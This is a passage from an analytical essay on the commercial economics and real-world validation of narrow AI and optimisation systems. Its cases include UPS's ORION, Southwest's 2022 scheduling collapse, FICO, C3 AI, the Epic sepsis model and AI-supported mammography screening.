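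The total can't serve as an average return on operations research because it counts only finalists for a prize that exists to publicise outstanding successes. Teams apply for the prize, and companies whose projects failed have no reason to enter. UPS's finance staff verified the figures in ORION's entry, and two coaches helped the team prepare. Checking each entry carefully would make the total more accurate, but it still wouldn't include the failed projects.

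Suppose 100 companies each spend $10 million on an optimisation project. Five of them gain $100 million each and become finalists, and the other 95 gain nothing. Together, the finalists gain $500 million, ten times what they spent. All 100 companies together spend $1 billion and lose half of it.

Adding up the benefits of different companies can also overstate the total gain to an industry. If one airline gains $400 million and $150 million of this is revenue taken from its rivals, the industry gains only $250 million. The award is good evidence that some narrow systems are extremely valuable, but it doesn't measure how often they fail, which a company considering such a project needs to know.

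### Why these systems lasted

ORION and yield management each had an objective their owners could measure. UPS monitored each delivery centre before, during and after deployment, and the team couldn't move on until the centre had shown a set improvement for at least two weeks. Managers who doubted ORION could check the mileage. Arguments about whether a cable-design program has produced a good cable are much harder to settle.

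Ordinary operations also supplied much of the data these systems needed. When a UPS driver delivers a parcel, a handheld computer records the location, and GPS devices in the vans record the path. UPS used these records to correct the maps it had bought. Airlines similarly learn about demand from their own bookings. When UPS gains a customer, it usually only has to add an address, while DEC had to write new rules for XCON when it introduced new products. Optimisation models still need changes when the business itself changes, but many everyday changes only require new data.

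The owners were also large enough to spread the fixed cost. Suppose $130 million of ORION's cost went on design and software, and the rest on preparing individual routes. At UPS's savings per driver, a courier with 550 drivers would save about $3.5 million a year and need 37 years to recover the $130 million. Levis said that other businesses often asked about ORION, but that UPS had tailored the algorithm closely to its own operations and that it did far more than most companies would need. UPS therefore couldn't easily turn this very profitable system into a product.

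### Selling the general part

Smaller companies can avoid much of the fixed cost by buying a solver and commissioning only a model of their own operation. Many planning problems are small enough, or allow enough time, for a commercial solver. ORION was an exception, because UPS found the standard mathematical formulation too slow and wrote its own search program.

The best-known commercial solvers are CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress. IBM sells CPLEX, and FICO, the credit-scoring company, sells Xpress. Both companies got their solvers by buying other software firms. Both also sell many other products, so their overall profits are weak evidence of whether solvers alone make a good business.

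Gurobi gives clearer evidence because optimisation is its main business. The company was founded in 2008, and Gurobi (2018) reported that more than 1,500 companies in over 40 industries used its solver. A later announcement, Thompson Street Capital Partners' *Thompson Street Announces Second Continuation Fund*, reports more than 1,200 customers. The two figures may count different things, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that Gurobi lost customers.

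Thompson Street, a private equity firm, bought Gurobi in 2017 and later sold it to a new fund that Thompson Street also manages, according to Business Wire. Gurobi's founders and managers put significant money into the deal, so people who knew the business well evidently expected it to keep growing, although its profits are not public.

A solver that cost $30 million a year to develop would need only $25,000 a year from each of 1,200 customers to cover that cost. A fast solver is also harder to copy than an expert-system shell was, and customers can check its speed by running the same model on two solvers. If one finds a good airline schedule in ten minutes and the other takes three hours, the time saved may be worth far more than the licence.

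A solver company can sell to banks, refineries and hospitals without offering anything like a general-purpose AI model. This suggests a supplier of narrow tools has better prospects if the tools share a component that is hard to build.

### The Southwest Airlines collapse

In December 2022, Southwest Airlines' optimisation software stopped receiving current data. A severe winter storm forced the airline to cancel almost all its flights from Denver and Chicago Midway, its two largest stations, for a day or more. About a quarter of its flight crews were based there. Crews normally worked three-day sequences of flights, so a crew that missed its first flight also left later ones without a crew.

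Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), testified to the Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the crew-scheduling software never stopped running, but cancellations came faster than staff could record the changes to each crew's assignments. Without up-to-date schedules, the software couldn't reassign crews to flights that needed them. It also couldn't work through a large backlog of broken schedules. On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days to get crews and aircraft back into position.

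In all, Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights and disrupted the journeys of over two million passengers. Fortune (2023) reported that the airline put the cost at more than $1.1 billion.

The pilots' union put more of the blame on management. The union's president, Murray (2023), testified in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that Southwest used one program to rearrange aircraft and another to rearrange crews. The aircraft program took little account of where crews were, so the two could produce contradictory plans. Other airlines had used the same crew software during the storm without trouble, and the union had warned Southwest about its scheduling since 2014. The union had its own reasons to criticise Southwest, but the airline's own review also found coordination problems.

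That review, which Southwest Airlines (2023) carried out with help from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, listed three main causes: too little winter equipment, waves of late cancellations that forced staff to use slow manual processes, and poor communication between teams. The software was only part of the failure. Southwest's chief executive, quoted by the journalist Steve Huff, said that its processes and technology "generally worked as designed". That may well be true, but they weren't designed for the situation where the airline most needed help.

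The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for poor telephone service, late flight notices and late or improper refunds, but made no finding about the scheduling software. The department also investigated whether Southwest had published unrealistic schedules, but closed that investigation without deciding. Southwest denied breaking the law.

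Southwest responded by buying more optimisation software. Its supplier developed a way to deal with backlogs of broken crew schedules and also offered it to other airlines. With shared software, one customer's failure can lead to an improvement for all of them. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), Southwest invested $112.4 million in its network control centre, including better tools for getting aircraft and crews back on schedule. In return, the department waived the last $11 million of the fine. Among the ten largest U.S. airlines, Southwest had risen from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing its flights.

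The department attributed the improvement to Southwest's investments. Southwest had spent over $1 billion on its operations in total, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new optimisation tools. Their value in a rare emergency is even harder to measure. If the $112.4 million reduced the yearly chance of another $1.1 billion collapse by two percentage points, it would save an average of $22 million a year and pay for itself in about five years. A manager might see no return in those five years, and might reasonably be tempted to delay the investment.

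Keeping people in charge didn't prevent the collapse at Southwest. Schedulers could take over from the software, but they couldn't handle thousands of changes by hand. A company that relies on a tool every day may no longer have enough staff to do the work without it.

### Microsoft adds a language model

Microsoft won the 2026 Edelman Award for a system that plans how to supply equipment to its data centres. The system combines optimisation with an assistant built on a general-purpose language model. The assistant explains the optimiser's plans and lets staff explore alternatives.

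For example, a planner might ask what would happen if a shipment of servers arrived two weeks late. The language model can turn the question into a change in the mathematical model, such as a later delivery date. The optimiser then calculates a new plan, and the language model describes the difference in plain English. The planner doesn't need to know mathematics or wait for a specialist.

INFORMS's *2026 Edelman Gala Celebrates Excellence* (2026) credits the assistant with reducing the supply team's workload by 23% and cutting decision time from days to minutes. Microsoft says the whole system more than halved the time to fulfil orders. But the system replaced a patchwork of manual processes, so much of that gain may have come from the optimiser rather than the assistant. Microsoft also sells AI products, so it benefits from a success like this.

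The arrangement makes a narrow system easier to use while keeping the optimiser's checks. If a plan must stay within a warehouse's capacity, the optimiser can enforce the limit however the language model words its explanation. The language model can still translate the question incorrectly. If it enters a delay for the wrong shipment, the optimiser will produce a sound plan for a situation the planner didn't ask about.

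Gurobi expects more products of this kind. In February 2026, it announced a laboratory to combine AI with optimisation, while maintaining that optimisation was still the best approach for most decision problems (Gurobi, 2026). A solver company can be expected to take that view, but it also has a commercial reason to welcome language models. Many companies have never used a solver because they had nobody who could write the mathematical model, and a language model that could do this would make them potential customers.

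## Narrow machine-learning companies: margins, custom work and survival

Machine learning removed one expense of owning an expert system, because engineers can retrain a model on newer cases instead of rewriting rules. But somebody still has to collect and label those cases, connect the program to the customer's computers and deal with its mistakes. A supplier's profit depends heavily on how much of this work it has to repeat for every customer.

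### Costs that return with each customer

Software trained to find fractures in one hospital's X-rays may do worse at another hospital that has different machines or older patients. The company selling it may therefore need some of the new hospital's X-rays, which radiologists label before engineers retrain the model. The engineers also have to connect the software to the hospital's image archive and test the result. If the hospital replaces its machines three years later, they have to repeat some of this work.

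Rare cases are especially expensive. To collect 100 examples of a fracture that appears in one X-ray in 10,000, the company has to search about a million X-rays. For a fracture ten times rarer it has to search ten million, and the improvement will help a tenth as many patients.

Maintenance adds to these companies' costs. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that teams can build a useful predictor quickly and then face massive costs to keep it running. Programmers call such deferred costs technical debt. A shortcut saves time now but keeps creating extra work until somebody fixes it.

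One cause is that a trained model mixes its inputs together. Suppose a bank's fraud model uses payment size and distance from the customer's home, and an engineer corrects an error in the distances. After retraining, the weight on size may change too, and a threshold that used to block 1% of payments might block 2%. Sculley and colleagues call this "changing anything changes everything". XCON's rules also affected each other, but its engineers could read them.

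Sculley and colleagues thought machine-learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out of it. If another department changes how it records dates, the model may start giving worse answers without an error message. The paper describes the experience of engineers at one company, Google, and doesn't estimate the maintenance costs in dollars. Google could also spread those costs over a huge number of searches and advertisements. A supplier with a separate model for each of 50 customers has 50 sets of connections to maintain and far less revenue to support each one.

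### When growth stops raising the margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as computing and support staff, but before research, sales and head-office costs. In 2020 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in *The New Business of AI and How It's Different from Traditional Software* that AI companies can look more like services companies, which need extra staff for each new project. In a short version of the argument, a16z put the gross margins of AI companies at around 50–60%, compared with 60–80% or more for software and 30–50% for services. It attributed the lower margins to the cost of computing, the people needed to prepare data and the many rare cases that AI products must handle.

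The firm admitted that these figures were anecdotal, and it didn't separate narrow products from broad ones. In 2026, two listed companies reported gross margins well outside the range, one above it and one below. FICO (2026), which sells credit scores and fraud detection, had a gross margin of 87% from April to June. *Turnaround on track* (2026) reports a gross margin of 32% from May to July for C3 AI, which sells AI applications to large organisations, or 50% excluding restructuring costs and staff pay in shares.

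A company can spend more on workers who handle rare cases than on computing. Suppose it charges 7 cents to read an invoice. Computing costs 1 cent per invoice, and one invoice in 20 also needs a worker, which costs another 50 cents. The worker adds an average of 2.5 cents per invoice, so the gross margin is 50%. If better software halved the number of invoices that need a person, the margin would rise to 68%. The supplier, as well as the customer, therefore has a reason to remove the person. a16z's *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* likewise describes human help with unusual cases as a burdensome cost that is hard to scale.

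Growth can't fix a cost that every customer brings. Suppose a supplier spends $6 million a year on a model that all its customers share, and charges each customer $500,000 a year. Let n be the number of customers, p the price, c the custom cost per customer and F the shared cost. Leaving out sales and other overheads:

profit margin = 1 − c/p − F/(n × p)

| Customers | Margin if custom work costs $200,000 each | Margin if custom work costs $50,000 each |
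|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 30% |
| 40 | 30% | 60% |
| 100 | 48% | 78% |
| 400 | 57% | 87% |

Growth shrinks only the last term, the shared cost spread across customers. With $200,000 of custom work per customer, the margin cannot exceed 60%, and most of the gain comes in the first hundred sales. The gross margin, which excludes the shared cost, is 60% regardless of the number of customers.

Rare cases can also lower the margin as the company grows, because later customers tend to be less like the early ones. At 100 customers and a 48% margin, another customer raises the margin only if its custom work costs less than $260,000. If the next 50 customers need $400,000 of work each, the margin falls to about 39%. Total profit still rises from $24 million to $29 million, so the company has good reason to accept these customers.

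In a later post, *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche*, a16z argues that a low gross margin at one moment doesn't show that a business is unsustainable. a16z has an interest in saying so because it invests in AI companies, but the point is fair for a young company whose direct costs are falling. It is therefore more useful to compare what a custom supplier spends to serve its fiftieth customer with what it spent on its fifth, but few companies publish those figures.

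### Element AI, Watson Health and Zillow Offers

Element AI, a Montreal company co-founded by Yoshua Bengio in 2016, raised US$257 million to bring machine learning to large businesses. In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it. The Globe and Mail reported a price of about US$230 million, less than Element AI had raised. ServiceNow wanted the researchers and their technology, and planned to wind down Element AI's work for customers.

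Element AI's main problem was probably its custom work rather than its models, since a capable buyer paid a large sum for the people who made the models. Each project started with a different company's data, and Element AI struggled to turn the results into products it could sell again. Management made this worse by hiring about 500 people before the company had a product that could earn enough to pay them.

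Watson Health, IBM's medical AI business, had all three kinds of trouble. One was a failure of the model in its best-known product, Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Doctors at one New York hospital had trained it partly on invented patients, and in 2018 the medical news site STAT published internal IBM documents that described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.

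In a separate project, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a custom Watson adviser that never went into regular use with patients. The hospital switched medical records systems during the project, but the adviser remained connected to the old one. University auditors criticised how the hospital bought and managed the work but said they had not judged the technology.

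IBM's managers had meanwhile advertised Watson well beyond what it could do and spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. In 2022 IBM sold most of the health business's data and analysis products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. These included medical databases and software for storing scans, which were also narrow products, but many customers already used them in much the same form.

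Zillow Offers was a different sort of business because Zillow, an American property website, used its models to trade on its own account. It bought houses, repaired them and tried to sell them at a small profit. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the business, along with a write-down of $304 million on houses it had overpaid for. Its chief executive said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

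A company that uses software to price the houses it buys can lose money even if the valuations are right on average, because owners know their houses well and are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose the software is equally likely to value a house $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low, and the company offers that amount. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the houses the company buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by an average of $10,000 per house. A test on past sales would not reveal this problem, because the average error would be zero.

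Management increased the damage by buying fast. Zillow bought 9,680 houses from July to September 2021 and sold only 3,032, so a fall in its estimates affected thousands of unsold houses. Shareholders who later sued alleged that managers had deliberately raised offers to win more purchases. Repairs were the custom part of the business, since every house needs different work. Zillow had already stopped signing new purchases in October because it couldn't keep up with repairs. Its largest competitor, Opendoor, carried on but has rarely made a profit, which suggests that the business would have been hard even with better managers.

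Zillow has published free estimates of house prices since 2006. Errors in these estimates cost the company little, because owners and buyers could ignore them and Zillow earned its money from advertising. That level of accuracy was enough for a useful tool but too low for Zillow to risk its own money on thousands of houses.

### FICO's score and FICO's software

Fair Isaac, now called FICO, was founded in 1956 and has outlasted most other companies that have sold predictions. Its credit score does one job, estimating how likely a borrower is to repay, and 90% of the top American lenders use it. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, FICO had revenue of $1.99 billion and net income of $652 million in the year to September 2025. Revenue rose to about $2.53 billion the following year.

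FICO also sells software, including its fraud filters and tools for other lending decisions. Both parts of the company are narrow compared with a general-purpose model, but their profits are very different.

| January–March 2026 | Scores | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $475.0 million | $216.7 million |
| Operating profit before shared company costs | $432.5 million | $62.6 million |
| Operating margin | 91% | 29% |

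The revenue figures come from FICO's quarterly accounts, and the profit figures from OpenCapital's pages on the Scores and Software businesses. The gap already existed in what appears to be fiscal 2023, for which edgar.tools' *Segment Information* shows margins of about 88% for Scores and 33% for Software.

A lender that buys a score needs almost nothing else from FICO. The credit bureaus, which record people's borrowing, already hold the data in a common form. They run the formula and pass on the number. A bank that buys fraud software has to connect it to its payment systems, set its own thresholds and keep it running day and night. But paid professional services made up only 8% of software revenue in that quarter, so most of the gap must come from other costs, such as development, hosting and sales, and from the price FICO can charge for a score.

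Price is a large part of it. *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that from July to September 2026, revenue from scores for new mortgages rose 72% while the number of scores fell by a high single-digit percentage. If the number fell 8%, the average price rose about 87%. But the Scores business also costs little to run, only $42.5 million in the quarter shown in the table. If FICO had halved all its prices and sold the same number of scores, the margin would still have been about 82%.

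FICO could charge so much because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, relied on its score for decades. A lender that wanted to sell them its loans couldn't simply switch to a cheaper score. The two companies' regulator weakened that protection in September 2026, when it let every lender that sells to them use VantageScore, a rival created by the three big credit bureaus, and then announced a single table of loan prices for both scores. FICO's shares fell 26.5% the next day. In October the company said it would cut about 15% of its workforce.

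A VantageScore costs $0.99, compared with $10 for FICO's mortgage score, and the credit bureau TransUnion has promised to hold the VantageScore price until the end of 2028. In September, 37% of the conventional loan applications created in Fannie Mae's software included a VantageScore (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). Some of those applications also included a FICO score, and FICO's chief executive says the company has seen no significant loss of volume. The regulator also plans to introduce a newer FICO score, with a full rollout in September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). FICO will probably remain profitable, but its margin may fall below 91%.

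FICO's challenger, VantageScore, is another narrow formula, not a general-purpose model, and it isn't necessarily winning on accuracy. Bolivar quotes a lender that has seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 receive a VantageScore of 708, which changes the price of the loan. A lender that may use either score has a reason to choose the one that gets its customer the cheaper loan. Competition between tools can therefore reward lenient scoring, and whoever holds the loan bears the loss if the borrower stops paying.

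Fraud detection depends less on a regulator and more on shared data. FICO says its software protects four billion payment cards. When many banks contribute fraud records to a common model, records from one bank can help protect the others. A bank that builds its own filter loses this benefit. AllMind's *FICO Q4 2025 Earnings Call* reports the company's own claim, made to investors in November 2025, that a new specialised model improved its analysis of transactions by more than 35% in areas such as fraud.

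Customers are also moving from FICO's separate software products to a common platform. In the year to June 2026, recurring revenue from the platform rose 62%, while recurring revenue from its other software fell 17%. The platform lets FICO reuse more of its work, much as a solver company does.

### Mobileye and a task set by law

Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells a chip and software that recognise vehicles, people and lane markings in images from a car's camera. The system costs about $50 a car, and carmakers have installed it in more than 200 million vehicles. Mobileye's revenue was about $2.1 billion in 2023, fell to $1.65 billion in 2024 while carmakers used up chips they had already bought, and recovered to about $1.9 billion in 2025.

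Mobileye's gross margin in 2024 was about 45%, or roughly two-thirds excluding an accounting charge for technology Intel acquired when it bought the company in 2017. Mobileye also had a net loss of about $3 billion that year, mostly because it wrote down the value recorded at the time of the purchase. The company has survived but is far less profitable than FICO.

Each new car model needs some custom work, because cameras sit at different heights and brakes respond differently. But a carmaker may sell hundreds of thousands of each model, and large parts manufacturers do much of the fitting. If adapting the system costs $5 million and the model sells 500,000 cars, that is $10 a car. For a model that sells 20,000 cars, it would be $250 a car, five times the price of the system.

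The law helps define what the system has to do. Since July 2024 the European Union has required automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping on all new cars, so carmakers all over the world need software for nearly the same task. FICO and Mobileye both benefited greatly from selling one product many times and from having data from many customers. They also benefited from an outside body that settled what the product was for, so neither company had to persuade each buyer to define the problem.

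European regulators have created steady demand for automatic emergency braking, a narrow system that acts without the driver's approval because a warning may come too late. This demand supports a business in narrow systems, but not in tools as Karnofsky defined them.

### Who pays for radiology software

By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Authorisation lets a company sell its software but doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. An American hospital usually receives the same fee for a scan whether or not software helps to read it.

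Separate payment can change this quickly. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying extra for computer-aided mammography in the early 2000s, and most screening centres adopted it despite doubtful evidence that it helped. In 2020 Medicare agreed to temporarily pay hospitals up to $1,040 for each eligible patient when they used a Viz.ai program that alerts specialists to a possible stroke. RadNet, which runs a large chain of imaging centres, has instead charged women about $40 for an optional AI analysis of their mammograms.

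Without a separate payment, the software has to save time or bring in more patients. If it cost $3 a scan and a radiologist's time cost $200 an hour, it would have to save 54 seconds on every scan to pay for itself. A program that looks for one condition may save nothing, because the radiologist still has to check the rest of the image for everything else. In this case, the product's narrowness reduces its value, even if the supplier can serve each new hospital cheaply.

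A hospital also has to review the security of each product, connect it to the image archive and train staff. If that costs $30,000 per product, ten products from ten suppliers cost $300,000 to set up. Hospitals therefore prefer to buy a collection of programs through one connection, which favours larger suppliers and pushes small ones to sell their businesses. The imaging company Nanox bought Zebra Medical Vision in 2021. In 2025 RadNet bought iCAD, a pioneer of computer-aided mammography, for about $103 million in shares. RadNet can use the software in its own centres and keep the savings as well as the sales revenue, which a start-up with a single program can't do.

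A supplier can sell a hospital 20 narrow programs, each tested for one condition, that together look to the hospital like something close to a general product. Drexler's model of many bounded services looks commercially sensible in this trade, as long as somebody pays to connect the services.

### C3 AI gives up on selling applications

For years C3 AI sold a catalogue of applications for particular industries, covering areas such as equipment failure and supply chains. In the year to April 2026 its revenue was $250.3 million, and it spent $192.1 million more cash than it brought in, according to Quartr's *C3.ai (AI) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Its gross margin was only 22% in the last quarter of that year, then recovered to 32% in the next.

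C3 AI classed almost none of this revenue as custom work. Subscriptions made up 94% of the total from May to July 2026, but the gross margin was still closer to that of a services company. This may be partly because a supplier can do a lot of work for individual customers and record the income as subscriptions. Falling sales probably also lowered the margin, because the costs of support staff and computing contracts don't fall as fast as revenue. The accounts don't show how much each factor contributed.

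C3 AI had a sensible way to reuse custom work. Customers could pay to speed up a planned feature, which the company then released to every subscriber to the product. C3 AI reports that income from these requests fell from $8.7 million to $1.8 million between the summers of 2025 and 2026.

C3.ai's founder, Thomas Siebel, returned as chief executive in June 2026, and the company reorganised its sales staff. By September he said the turnaround was on track, and quarterly free cash flow had reached $2.1 million. But revenue for August to October was $53.2 million, 29% less than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its full-year forecast on 2 December and that its shares fell 34.5% the next day.

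Siebel announced at the same time that C3 AI's only product would be C3 Code, a program for building AI applications, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai CEO Siebel declares C3 Code the company's only product* (2026). Prices start at $1,000 a month for unlimited users, plus charges that rise with a customer's computing use. The company expects this to shorten its sales cycle and improve its gross margin.

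The plan resembles that of the companies that sold expert-system shells in the 1980s, which also left the custom work to the buyer. Unlike those companies, which were usually paid once, C3 AI will earn more if a customer's application succeeds. But the starting price is only $12,000 a year. At that price, C3 AI would need about 17,700 customers to keep its revenue at the latest quarter's level for a full year, and it closed 22 agreements from May to July.

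### Which property costs more

Custom work costs the supplier more than narrowness does. FICO's credit score is among the narrowest products in the industry and has one of the highest margins, while C3 AI sold applications for many industries at much lower margins. The comparison is rough, because FICO had a protected market and C3 AI was shrinking. But two other cases also suggest that custom work is the greater burden. Element AI had trouble reusing its projects, and IBM resold Watson Health's standard products after the unit's most ambitious custom work had failed.

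Narrowness hurts a company more in other ways. It makes the company vulnerable to a single decision, as FICO's shareholders found in September, and it reduces what a customer will pay when the job is much wider than the product, as it often is in radiology. Neither problem raises the cost of serving the next customer, and a company can sometimes reduce both by selling several narrow products together.

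Advocates of tool AI should therefore expect private suppliers to do best where many customers share a task and agree on how to measure success. A task specific to one factory or hospital will more often need an in-house team, public money or a cheaper way to customise.

Safety checks can also add to the cost of custom work. Suppose a law required the supplier in the earlier example to test its system separately on each customer's cases, at $60,000 per customer per year. The highest possible margin would fall from 90% to 78% for the standard product, and from 60% to 48% for the custom one. Both products might survive that, but a supplier whose customers each pay only $100,000 a year would probably have to raise its price or skip the test.

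## How narrow systems are checked in practice, and what the checks miss

A narrow system usually has one job with a recognisable right answer, so it is far easier to test than a chatbot. But most of these tests are verification, which checks the software against its designers' specification. Some of the worst failures happened because the specification was wrong or incomplete, which only validation in real use can reveal. Owners have often done that validation late or left it to outsiders.

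### Rules that agree with each other

A set of rules is consistent if no two rules give contradictory answers to the same case, and complete if every possible case gets an answer. In the early 1980s, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote a program to check both properties in the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. The program listed the combinations of conditions that could affect a decision, then reported any that no rule covered or that two rules answered differently.

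Suppose a bank's lending rules depend on three yes-or-no questions: whether the applicant has missed a payment, whether the loan exceeds a year's income, and whether the applicant can offer security. That makes 2³ = 8 cases, which a clerk can check by hand. Twenty questions make about a million cases, which a computer can still check easily. Now suppose the rules refuse everyone who has missed a payment and approve everyone else. The bank would then lend ten years' income to somebody with no security. Checking the rules against each other can't find this mistake, because they cover every case and never contradict each other.

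To find a narrow program's errors, somebody has to compare its answers with an expert's, and a small comparison proves little. A program that is wrong in 6% of cases has a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of getting all 50 randomly chosen cases right. DEC tested XCON on only 50 orders, and its factories then found many faults the test had missed.

### Proving that a plan is optimal

Optimisation offers a much stronger check. Suppose an airline needs reserve crews to cover at least 40 weekday shifts and 20 weekend shifts. A crew on a standard contract costs $8,000 a week and covers four weekday shifts and one weekend shift. A crew on a weekend contract costs $6,000 and covers two weekday shifts and three weekend shifts. With x standard crews and y weekend crews, and costs in thousands of dollars, the problem is:

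minimise 8x + 6y

subject to 4x + 2y ≥ 40, x + 3y ≥ 20, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

A solver recommends eight standard crews and four weekend crews, at a cost of $88,000. Multiplying the constraints and adding them, as with the feed mill, proves that no plan is cheaper. Here the multipliers are 1.8 for weekdays and 0.8 for weekends:

1.8(4x + 2y) + 0.8(x + 3y) = 8x + 6y ≥ (1.8 × 40) + (0.8 × 20) = 88

The left side is the cost of any plan, so every plan that covers the shifts costs at least $88,000. Finding the multipliers is itself an optimisation problem, called the dual. The solver searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound, subject to two limits: the multipliers can't be negative, and the combined left side can't exceed the cost of either contract. The search is hard, but anyone can check the result with a pocket calculator, without trusting the solver.

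The proof rules out every cheaper plan, which no number of test cases could do. But, as at the mill, it covers only the model. If the airline's records are out of date and it really needs 30 weekend shifts, the plan is ten shifts short even though the arithmetic is correct. If half the crews are in Denver and the flights leave from Chicago, the plan fails on the first day because the model has no constraint on location. Southwest's crew software had a similar problem in December 2022, when it no longer had current data on the crews. UPS found the constraints missing from ORION only after its team followed the routes in a car.

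### The Epic sepsis model

Trained models come with no such proof, so their owners rely on measured error rates. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

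Independent researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's figure. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

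One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that his team and Epic defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to doctors or patients. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had checked its model against a different definition from the one doctors needed.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score for the model could partly reflect that suspicion. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's performance across hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

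Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

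| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. Most alerts were still false because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan sample, about 41 developed sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them and about 163 of the other 959, so only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.

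If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, its alerts would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's test, even when both have the same product and have trained it locally. On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded some of the fastest cases, patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

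By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but no independent test of it across several health systems had appeared. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan results. Convenience is a likely reason, since the model came from the company that already ran the hospitals' records. The model's narrowness made a proper test possible, but nothing forced anyone to run one before buying.

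### Two generations of mammogram software

The FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, after promising studies on collections of test images. Extra payments from Medicare then helped it spread. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, at a nationwide cost of more than $400 million a year, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*. Medicare paid only a small part of this, with screening fees for the software of $33.7 million in 2008, according to a review, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

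Results in ordinary use were disappointing. In 625,625 American mammograms from 2003 to 2009, radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The study wasn't randomized, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. But the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software found a smaller share of cancers with it.

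The same kind of software did better in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized trial of 31,057 women in which one reader with the software found about as many cancers as two readers without it. But replacing the second reader with software cost an extra £227 per 1,000 women in busy screening units and £590 in quiet ones. American clinics had mostly added the software to a single reader, so it didn't replace a second reader there.

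Newer software has much better evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. The software sorted each mammogram for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers.

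The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a woman has been told that her mammogram is clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise the rate by more than 20%. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software passed. But the interval includes increases of up to 18%, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

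Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the usual method, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the work of reading mammograms fell by 44%. This narrow tool was very useful without acting alone. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and most of the saving came from dropping the second reader in most cases.

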